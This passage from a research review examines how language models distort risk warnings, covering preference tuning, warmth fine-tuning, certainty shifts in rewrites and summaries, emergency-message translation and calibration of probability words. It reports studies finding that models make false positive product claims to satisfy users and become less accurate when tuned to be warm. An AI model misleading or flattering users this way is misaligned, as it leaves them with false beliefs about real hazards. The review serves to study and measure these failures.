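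A small human evaluation gives some independent support for the basic finding. Three annotators rated emotional expression in 50 pairs of summaries, with fairly good agreement. The SFT versions averaged 3.4 and the RLHF versions 2.1. Tuning probably made these summaries less emotionally expressive, but the size and cause of the effect remain unclear.

Sentiment is also different from warning strength. "Boil tap water before drinking it until Friday" is a good warning with almost no emotion, while "This horrible storm has everyone terrified" is emotional but gives no odds or advice. The variance in sentiment across a set of summaries can also fall because cheerful summaries became less cheerful, which has nothing to do with hazards. The result is most relevant to severity and urgency, but neither study counted words such as "serious" and "immediately" separately.

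### Training for warmth and training on medicine

Two further experiments compared models before and after training other than preference tuning. Both help in judging what effects a change of style can have.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies. The method involved no raters, preference pairs or reward model, so it doesn't count as preference tuning.

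The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual and medical knowledge. The increase was 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the researchers had reworded as questions about a relative. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on ordinary questions was below 9 points in every test. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

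Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, errors still rose by an average of 7 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors in these models rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Warmth therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in errors.

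This matters for warnings only if preference tuning makes models warmer. That is plausible, because Puri and Prakash's reward model learned to score reassurance or hedging more highly when its training pairs favoured politeness. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure warmth before and after preference tuning. They also counted only wrong answers, so a warm reply that names the right side effect but calls it "nothing to panic about" would pass their test.

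*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) examined text closer to a health warning. It compared three medical models with three general models from the same families and used language models to grade how risky their answers would be for patients. The average risk scores of all six models fell between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, too close together to tell apart.

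The kinds of risk also changed in ways the averages don't show. The medical versions of Mistral and Phi gave less risky advice about doses but sounded more overconfident. Their developers had trained them further on medical literature, and the researchers think the models picked up its assured tone. Med42, a medical version of Llama trained on example instructions and answers, also gave less risky advice about doses but did not become more overconfident. The choice of training text affected how sure the models sounded even without preference tuning. Someone comparing a base model with a finished medical chatbot could easily attribute that effect to preference tuning.

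### Why the directions differ

The main studies of preference tuning disagree about direction, but they also differ in almost everything else.

| Study | Task | Source of preferences | What the researchers measured | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Exam questions | Human raters | Hedges and boosters | Boosters outnumbered hedges |
| Leng and colleagues | Common-sense questions | Preference datasets | Confidence from 0 to 10 | Higher |
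| *Machine Bullshit* | Shopping advice | Immediate user satisfaction | Positive claims about products | More false claims |
| Liang and colleagues | Questions about images | GPT-4V | Hedges | 2.3 times as many |
| Krasitskii and colleagues | Summaries | Preference pairs | Variance of sentiment | Lower |

How much a hedge helps depends on the task. It gains nothing in an exam answer but offers some protection in an image description, which makes many small claims. Questions about risk can resemble any of the tasks, so the same tuned model could err in different ways. It could sound too sure when asked "What is the maximum daily dose?", which is like an exam question. It could be too vague when asked "What side effects should I expect?", which calls for a list of claims that may each need a different degree of certainty. It could be too reassuring when asked "Is it safe to drink with this?",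 which is more like the shopping task because the user is probably hoping for a yes.

The source of the preferences probably matters as much. In the image study, GPT-4V's labels favoured hedges, and the tuned model then hedged more. Liang and colleagues also labelled pairs by using the model's internal activity to judge how well each answer matched the image. With those labels, preferred and rejected answers had almost the same number of hedges (3,032 and 2,977), so changing the labelling method was enough to remove the preference for hedges from the data. They counted these hedges only in the training pairs, not in the trained model's answers, so the effect on the model's own hedging is still an inference. In Zhou and colleagues' audit of public datasets, human raters tended to disfavour hedges. This fits the opposite result for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own preference data may have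 differed from those datasets.

Even studies of the same model could disagree if they measured different things. For example, tuning might change "This drug causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients" to "I'm confident that this drug may affect the liver in some patients". The new sentence adds a booster ("I'm confident") to the model's certainty and a hedge ("may") to the hazard. A researcher measuring stated confidence would conclude that the model had become more certain, while one counting hedges would conclude that it had become vaguer. Neither measure would capture the loss of "serious" and "1 in 100".

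## Experiments on rewriting, summarising and translating

Several recent studies compared scientific findings, X-ray reports, essays and emergency messages with versions that models had rewritten. The models often changed a text's instructions, how certain it sounded or how widely its claims applied.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues, who introduced the term certainty distortion, define it with a simple formula. If c is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in a rewrite is:

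δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

δ is positive for an upward shift and negative for a downward one. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero, so it counts slight and drastic changes equally. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini read both versions and decide which sounded more certain, rather than calculating c. Its decisions matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual rater's did.

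Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, either as paraphrases or as sentences for the *New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, either as paraphrases or in simpler language for a patient. The table shows how often rewriting changed a sentence's certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-rays, paraphrase | X-rays, simplified |
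| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The highest rates come from the news task, which fits the definition least well. The researchers asked the model for a sentence "suitable for publication" and did not tell it to keep the meaning. Most of the changes were also slight. When the researchers counted only pairs in which one version was clearly more certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

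Different prompts may also explain part of the gap between science and X-rays. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which forces models to replace wording such as "may suggest", but the prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences did not. The simplification prompt required models to preserve all clinical information, and four of the five models had their lowest rate on that task. Belem and colleagues suggest instead that models reproduce familiar phrasing from the many general scientific claims in their training data, whereas they have no prior information about an individual patient's lungs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

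Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both science and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences. Llama was balanced on science but raised certainty only 0.6 times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences.

Hedged sentences have more room to become certain than plain ones, so the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the science sentences with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the sentences that already sounded confident. For example, Gemini rewrote "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact"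 to say that the analysis "proves" it.

Shortening explains some of the increases in certainty, because a model that cuts words may cut hedges such as "possibly" first. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

### When more certainty means less caution

In two invented examples, deleting the hedge from "This drug may cause liver damage" strengthens a warning, but deleting it from the reassurance "This lump is probably benign" removes a reason for caution. The overall effect of a bias toward greater certainty therefore depends on the ratio of warnings to reassurances.

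Belem and colleagues didn't separate hazards from reassurances, so we can't tell from their rates how often a rewrite made a reader less cautious. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 19.9% and lowered it in 9.2%. To see how much the missing split matters, we can assume that these rates were the same for hazards and reassurances, and that every sentence was one or the other.

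- If 80% of the sentences were about hazards, about 18% of the rewrites would sound more alarming than the original and 11% less alarming.
- If half were about hazards, the two figures would be equal, at about 15%.
- If 20% were about hazards, 11% would sound more alarming and 18% less.

The same upward bias could therefore strengthen the warnings in a set of reports, weaken them or have no overall effect.

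Rewrites in the study that added certainty could make a finding sound more serious or less serious. One X-ray report described an area in the right lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and the rewrite said it indicated "a strong likelihood of pneumonia", which makes the patient sound sicker. Another report said that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The rewrite said "The heart is a normal size", which removes a hint that a doctor might want to follow up. GPT-5.4 mini gave both rewrites the maximum score for increased certainty.

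Heavily hedged X-ray sentences can also be reassuring. Among the examples that GPT-5.4 mini ranked as least certain, one says that an indentation "could possibly represent a mass", while another says that a finding "could potentially be projectional", meaning it may only be an effect of the X-ray's angle. Without the hedges, the first could frighten a healthy patient and the second could lead a doctor to dismiss a real problem.

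Some changes to warnings barely affect certainty. One original sentence reported that 4.7% of patients on otamixaban, a blood thinner, had to stop because of bleeding, compared with 1.7% in the other group. The rewrite said only that "significantly more patients" on otamixaban had to stop. GPT-5.4 mini scored the two versions as almost equally certain, although a reader of the rewrite can't tell whether bleeding affected one patient in twenty or half of them. In another pair, a sentence about longer exercise sessions changed from "is recommended" to "It is suggested". This counted as a downward shift in certainty, but its practical effect is to weaken an instruction.

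### Larger models and repeated rewriting

Larger models did not solve the problem. In the news task, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. It was about the same for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%) and the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%). For X-ray paraphrases, Claude hardly improved with size, and GPT-5.4 mini did better than both GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4.

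Size also affected the direction of the changes. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of news rewrites and lowered it in 31%. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it, and an older automatic classifier showed the same tendency in that model. The upward bias is therefore common, but not every model has it.

The results were more lopsided for whole documents. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In 800 full X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. However, the reports average about six sentences, so if the changes were independent of each other, between 11% and 26% of reports would contain at least one. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they did not check the document version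 of their method against human raters.

People may also read a warning that models have rewritten several times. For example, a hospital's software could simplify a report, a patient could ask a chatbot to shorten it, and a relative could have the short version translated. To simulate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. Nearly all the change in science sentences happened in the first rewrite, but the change in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain barely changed.

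One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions, the wording became "may be present" and then "are present". A model given only the previous version has no record of the original "could", so it has no basis for restoring the doubt. The X-ray reports also started with more hedges, at 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the science sentences. The researchers present this higher rate as a possible reason for the difference, but did not test it.

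Repeated translation seems to have a similar effect. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, using 17 combinations of languages, models and sequences. Hedges became rarer, while words that present a claim as known or backed by evidence became more common. *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, by Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, found that repeated translation distorts information more generally, and that the amount of distortion depends on the languages and on how complicated the translation chain is.

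### Summaries that apply a finding too widely

A summary can mislead even if it keeps every hedge. If a trial found a drug safe in healthy adults under 40 and the summary says "the drug is safe", a reader who is pregnant or aged 75 can't tell that the trial didn't test it on people like them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

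They counted a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features. The examples here are constructed.

| Feature | Narrow original | Broad summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No number or limit on who is affected | "12% of patients felt dizzy" | "Patients feel dizzy" |
| Present tense instead of past | "The drug did not damage the liver in this trial" | "The drug does not damage the liver" |
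| Advice instead of a finding | "Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" | "People at risk of stroke should take the drug" |

The first change removes the odds of a side effect, and the second turns a limited result into a general reassurance. The third could lead someone to take a drug without hearing about its risks. Among the models analysed in detail, the most common change was to drop a number or other limit, as in the first row.

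DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised when summarising. The share of summaries with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the share of originals with one, depending on the model and prompt. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, a difference of 45 points. When the prompt asked ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The differences were much smaller for the Claude models, ranging from −1 to 20 points.

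Peters and Chin-Yee's measure is strict, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" is enough to make a conclusion count as broad, and many readers would draw the same lesson from both. They checked only whether the original had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence supported it. Their results show that most of the models changed the scope of findings, but not how often this would mislead a patient.

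They also found an effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. All five of their models distorted it more when they always chose the most probable word, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so a setting that keeps a summary's scope narrow might still remove its hedges.

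### Whether people do better

Human writers also exaggerate. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on through press releases, news and social media. They also used their method to compare the science sentences with journalists' reports of the same findings. Certainty differed in 23.9% of the pairs, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% when models wrote the news sentence.

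This comparison probably favours the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version human raters judged to be a close match to the original, so many of the worst distortions may never have entered the sample, while the models' output was not filtered this way. The journalists also had whole articles in which to give context, while the models had to fit everything into one sentence.

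Peters and Chin-Yee made a better comparison for medicine, between models' summaries of 100 articles and the expert summaries of the same articles that *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain one. This part of the study covered only versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out the Claude models, which had overgeneralised least in the test on abstracts, so the ratio doesn't apply to language models in general.

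Specialist medical editors therefore seem to preserve the limits of a finding better than these chatbots. It is less clear that the chatbots do worse than ordinary university press officers, who may want their university's research to sound important.

### Edits that change the argument

People also ask models to edit text they have written themselves, such as a workplace safety notice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three models revised the essays using feedback from a human expert, and the researchers compared these revisions with the students' own. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

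A student wrote in one essay that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain, and reversed the reason for it by saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A measure of certainty would detect the missing "perhaps" but might not detect the reversal, which is the more serious error.

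Another student's objections to self-driving cars included "instances in which the technology is not equipped to make a decision". In a general edit, GPT-5 mini replaced this with an admission that "the technology is imperfect". The new version contains no hedge, but it leaves out what could go wrong. It resembles the vague answers that scored well in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests of reward models.

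The edits also contained roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative, as the originals. Krasitskii and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries became flatter after preference tuning. This may be because summaries, unlike essay revisions, have to leave things out, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that models make every text calmer.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who let the chatbot write much of the text. If the same happened with a question such as "Is this product dangerous?", a writer could end up with a balanced discussion instead of a warning. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

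### Translated emergency messages

Emergency services have a strong reason to translate by machine, because even an accurate warning is useless if it arrives too late. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) describes a system at the US National Weather Service that cut the time to translate hurricane information into Spanish from an hour to less than ten minutes. The service paused its translations in April 2025 when a contract lapsed.

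The researchers did not test that system. They had ChatGPT-4o translate earthquake instructions from an Australian government website into Chinese and Spanish. They then cut the text to about half its length, keeping the passages that seemed to contain mistakes, and asked university students what they should do according to the translations. The students were native speakers and had not seen the English.

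One instruction was "Do not use a doorway" unless it is close and known to be strong enough to bear a load. This refers to sheltering under the door frame, but the Spanish version used *puerta*, which normally means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood the instruction. Others thought they should not open a door or walk through one. Among the Chinese speakers, 66% understood it. Some other odd translations caused little confusion. The Chinese word used for "cover" usually refers to covering fire in battle, yet 94% of readers worked out that they should shelter under something.

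These errors affect the instruction to act, while the hazard sounds as likely and as severe as before. The study had no group of English readers, and "Do not use a doorway" is hard to understand in English too, so ChatGPT's translation can't be the only reason that 56% of Spanish speakers didn't give the right answer. Ayvazyan and colleagues recommend rewriting the English first. They also found that by April 2025, six months after they made the first translations, ChatGPT translated "doorway" correctly without special instructions.

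*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) covered many more languages. It examined how well models translate crisis information and, separately, whether a model judges the same emergency as equally urgent in every language.

For the first question, they had four models translate texts about COVID-19 between English and 30 other languages, then scored the overlap with human translations out of 100. Three of the four scored lower on average when translating from English, the direction an English-speaking agency's warnings have to go, than when translating into it. The best, a dedicated translation system called NLLB-200, averaged 32 from English and 41 into it. The scores for individual languages need checking. NLLB-200 reportedly scored 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde and under 6 for Latin American Spanish, the reverse of what the amount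 of text available in each would suggest. Some scores may be listed beside the wrong language, though this wouldn't affect the averages.

For the second question, they used ChatGPT to write 100 short emergency scenarios, translated them with a small version of NLLB-200, and had Llama 3.2 label their urgency. One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area, with evacuation and repair teams needed "instantly". Llama's labels varied widely:

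| Language | Urgency label |
| --- | --- |
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not urgent |

The Marathi version still describes a large gas leak and says that the teams must go urgently, so the fault lies with Llama's label rather than the translation. Llama also gave questionable labels to untranslated English messages. It rated strong winds that "could cause minor damage to property" as high urgency, but fast-rising rivers that required emergency shelters as only medium.

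The scenario about strong winds also contains a real translation error. The Marathi and Amharic versions keep the warning about the wind but leave out the English message's request for help with securing loose objects and trimming trees. These translations came from NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system rather than a preference-tuned chatbot, so an omitted instruction is not in itself a sign of preference tuning.

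The unstable labels could still be dangerous if an emergency service used a model to sort incoming messages, because the gas leak reported in Amharic would get the lowest priority. But Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested a version of Llama that has only 1 billion parameters and doesn't officially support Marathi or Amharic. Eight students who labelled the scenarios were much more consistent than the model. The experiment shows that this model labels urgency poorly in languages it doesn't officially support, not that warnings lose urgency when translated.

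### Possible causes

These studies used finished chatbots, and none compared the same model's rewrites of a text before and after preference tuning. Belem and colleagues list tuning as one of several possible explanations for the upward shifts. They cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that boosters outnumbered hedges after RLHF, but note that it came from question answering, not rewriting.

Models may instead have learned the habits of different kinds of writing from their training text. Science journalists often drop hedges, so a model that imitates the *New York Times* might drop them too. In the news task, Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Such imitation doesn't explain why certainty also rose in plain paraphrases of sentences from X-ray reports, since radiologists often hedge.

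The researchers tested a third explanation, that models strengthen claims they already believe. They asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific claim and found almost no relationship between the answers and the shifts in certainty.

If preference tuning is responsible, its effect must vary between developers, because Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. The effect must also depend on the task. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that hesitant phrases that didn't reflect real doubt about the evidence were about twice as frequent in texts models had written themselves as in texts by human experts and non-experts. A model might therefore hedge freely in its own answer about a drug's side effects but delete the hedges from a leaflet that a user asks it to shorten.

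## Tests of how models match words to probabilities

A model has to interpret probability words when it summarises a warning and choose them when it explains a risk estimate. Researchers test these skills separately. In a word-to-number test, the model reads a word such as "unlikely" and gives a percentage. In a number-to-word test, it gets a percentage, or data that imply one, and picks a word.

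*Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023) describes the two tasks as halves of a game. For example, one player knows that a chance is 63% and says "likely". The other hears only the word and guesses 70%, an error of 7 points. GPT-4 and human volunteers played the guessing half with 23 phrases, and GPT-4's guesses differed from people's no more than people's differed from each other. GPT-4's guesses covered a wider range than people's. Setting the phrases in medical or investment advice made little difference to GPT-4's guesses or people's.

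### From words to numbers

Older models did badly at matching words to probabilities. Sileo and Moens tested whether GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, could tell which of two probability words fitted a sentence. It did no better than chance. After they trained RoBERTa, another small model, on examples of the task, its accuracy rose from 53% to 84%. Two researchers averaged about 90%.

Large chat models later came much closer to people. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 words and phrases into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and compared the percentages the models assigned with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17, and GPT-4 on 12. Some of these differences were small, such as GPT-3.5's median for "probable", which was 5 points from the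 human median. GPT-4's median was 15 points from the human one for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even".

Translation could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the sentences were in Chinese, perhaps because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. If the event is a side effect, the reader will underestimate its probability.

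In the broadest comparison, which appeared in August 2026, Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven words without any surrounding sentence and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. The models put the words in the same order as people and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the expected values. They varied most on "possible", which averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. This result doesn't fit well with Kejriwal's suggestion that models average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text. People's readings of "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%, so their average would be well below 51%.

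Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The percentages for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the two words divided the scale exactly. People's added up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' values were roughly 5 points higher per word. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference was only borderline significant.

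Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model writes "side effects are unlikely", it may be using "unlikely" for a higher chance than the reader infers, falsely reassuring the reader. A five-point difference is small, however, compared with the standard deviation of 21 points that Wintle and colleagues found in readers' interpretations of "unlikely".

The warning also assumes that models use a word for the same probabilities they assign to it when reading. Researchers checked this with a round-trip test. For example, if a model chose "unlikely" for 20% and, in a separate query, converted "unlikely" to 25%, the error would be 5 percentage points. Always answering 50% gives an average error of 25 points.

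| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| *Always answering 50* | *25.0* |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four models did worse than the constant answer. To test whether their answers were related to the original numbers, the researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and recalculated the error. Mistral 7B did no better than its own shuffled answers, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. The other two did better than chance despite their large errors. A low error doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model, since a model that turned 60% into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 60% would get a perfect score.

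Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance, and gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text.

### Whose uncertainty the word expresses

A probability word in a warning usually reports someone else's judgement, so a model should interpret the word as the writer meant it, whether or not the model's training supports the claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asking how likely Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the ten models matched the typical answer of 94 people better than the average individual did.

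The models did worse when the sentences contained trivia claims that they could recognise as true or false. On average, the six best models gave the same word a probability 7 points lower when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People's answers also depended on whether the claim was true, but much less.

This also affected free writing. The researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, it wrote of a "possible link". Softening a false claim about vaccines is helpful, but the same tendency could weaken a true warning that contradicts the model's training, such as the first report that a widely used drug damages the liver.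 However, two headlines are only an illustration, and the 2026 study of certainty distortion, which Belem also led, found almost no relationship between models' agreement with a claim and how they changed its certainty.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked how often a model is right when it attaches a given phrase to its own answer. They fitted a score from 0 to 1 to each phrase so that the scores best predicted which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, "I think" scored 0.71, "very likely" 0.36 and "likely" 0, although people read "very likely" as much more confident than "I think".

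The researchers seem to have rescaled the scores, because the lowest in the table is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1. If so, GPT-4o's zero for "likely" means only that it was the least reliable phrase on the list. The score doesn't show that GPT-4o takes "likely" to mean "impossible", because nobody asked the model what the word meant. The researchers also fitted the scores to only about 300 questions from each dataset, so the score for a rarely used phrase could depend on a handful of answers.

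Duan and colleagues' result for school mathematics is easier to interpret. They predicted which of GPT-4o's answers were right from how confident its phrasing sounded to people. The predictions scored 0.41 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, so trusting the more confident-sounding answers would not have helped a reader. But the test concerned the model's confidence in its own answers, and GPT-4o might still describe the probability of a hazard accurately.

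### From numbers to words

Number-to-word tests need careful scoring. In an early test, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as heights, and had it choose a word for the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. GPT-4 beat random guessing, but it got a near-perfect score on one metric by choosing the same word however wide the range was.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, whose study appeared in July 2026, simulated 100 predictions. Each was a list of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, like the output of a forecasting program that had run 100 times. They drew the lists from Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with ten values for each of two settings:

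- The peak, m, ranged from 5% to 95% and represented the likelihood of the event.
- The concentration, k, ranged from 50 to 950. A higher value put the probabilities closer together and represented a more certain prediction.

In the standard notation for Beta distributions, α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.

The prompt placed each list in one of six settings. Floods, cancer and anaphylactic shock from a painkiller had high stakes, gambling had medium stakes, and restaurants and hikes to see the aurora had low stakes. The model had to choose one of seven likelihood terms from the IPCC scale and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". With ten temperatures and ten repeats, each model gave 60,000 answers.

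The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that agree. If a model gives the same word in nine of ten answers, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so it scores 0.8.

The calibration score measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers. The researchers took every pair of predictions that the model had described with different words. A pair earned 1 point if the stronger word went with the higher number, half a point if the numbers were equal and nothing if the stronger word went with the lower number. They divided the total by the number of pairs, then multiplied the result by log(words used) / log(7), which lowers the score when a model leaves some words unused.

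| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
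| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 assigned a single likelihood word to each value of m and moved up the scale as m rose. Several small models were consistent mainly because they kept repeating a few words. Higher temperatures slightly improved calibration for most models but made them less consistent. Part of the improvement in calibration may come from the penalty, since more random answers use more of the words.

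The penalty also makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that used two words in perfect order would score 0.36, the same as one that used four words at random. The scores depend on the length of the list too. With five likelihood words instead of seven, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 and DeepSeek R1 7B's rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

The calibration score depends only on order, so a model could exaggerate every risk and still get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also compared the chosen words with official and expert ranges. All nine models overstated likelihood on average, GPT-5.4 by only 1 point. Its typical error in either direction was 8 points. Measured against the midpoints of the IPCC ranges, even the best possible choice of words would be off by 6 points on average, so GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate as the list allowed. The other models' errors ranged from 24 to 41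 points.

Overstating the chance of a flood makes a warning stronger, so the small models' results are evidence against the idea that models generally understate risks. But these models may have overstated the chances only because they tended to give the same answer regardless of the likelihood. A model that always answered "likely" would overstate the chances by about 33 points on average, because the simulated likelihoods averaged 50% and the midpoint of "likely" is 83%.

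### Why giving the answer didn't help

The models might have failed because they couldn't work out the peak and spread of 100 numbers. To test this, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the experiment with m and k in the prompt. No model improved, and several small ones got slightly worse, although the scores varied less between settings. The researchers concluded that the models' difficulty was in turning a known number into a word.

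For likelihood, this conclusion is reasonable. A model that can identify the peak as 15% should be able to choose a weaker word for it than for a peak of 85%. However, the format may have made the task harder, because the prompt allowed only the chosen words in the answer. DeepSeek R1, which is designed to reason before answering, had the lowest likelihood score.

The conclusion is weaker for uncertainty, because the words had no official ranges and the prompt didn't specify whether a k of 50 should count as "highly uncertain". The simulated predictions were also all fairly precise. By the formulas above, their standard deviations ranged from less than 1 percentage point for the narrowest list to about 7 for the most spread-out. Someone could sensibly call them all "highly certain" and get a calibration score of 0 for using only one phrase. Still, the models chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat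 uncertain" almost regardless of the data, which is unhelpful. Part of the poor result came from the choice of measure. When the researchers scored the same answers against variance instead of k, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54.

### Whether high stakes change the answer

People tend to read the same probability word as a higher chance when the outcome is more serious. If models had the same tendency when writing, they might choose a milder word for a 15% chance of anaphylactic shock than for a 15% chance of seeing the aurora.

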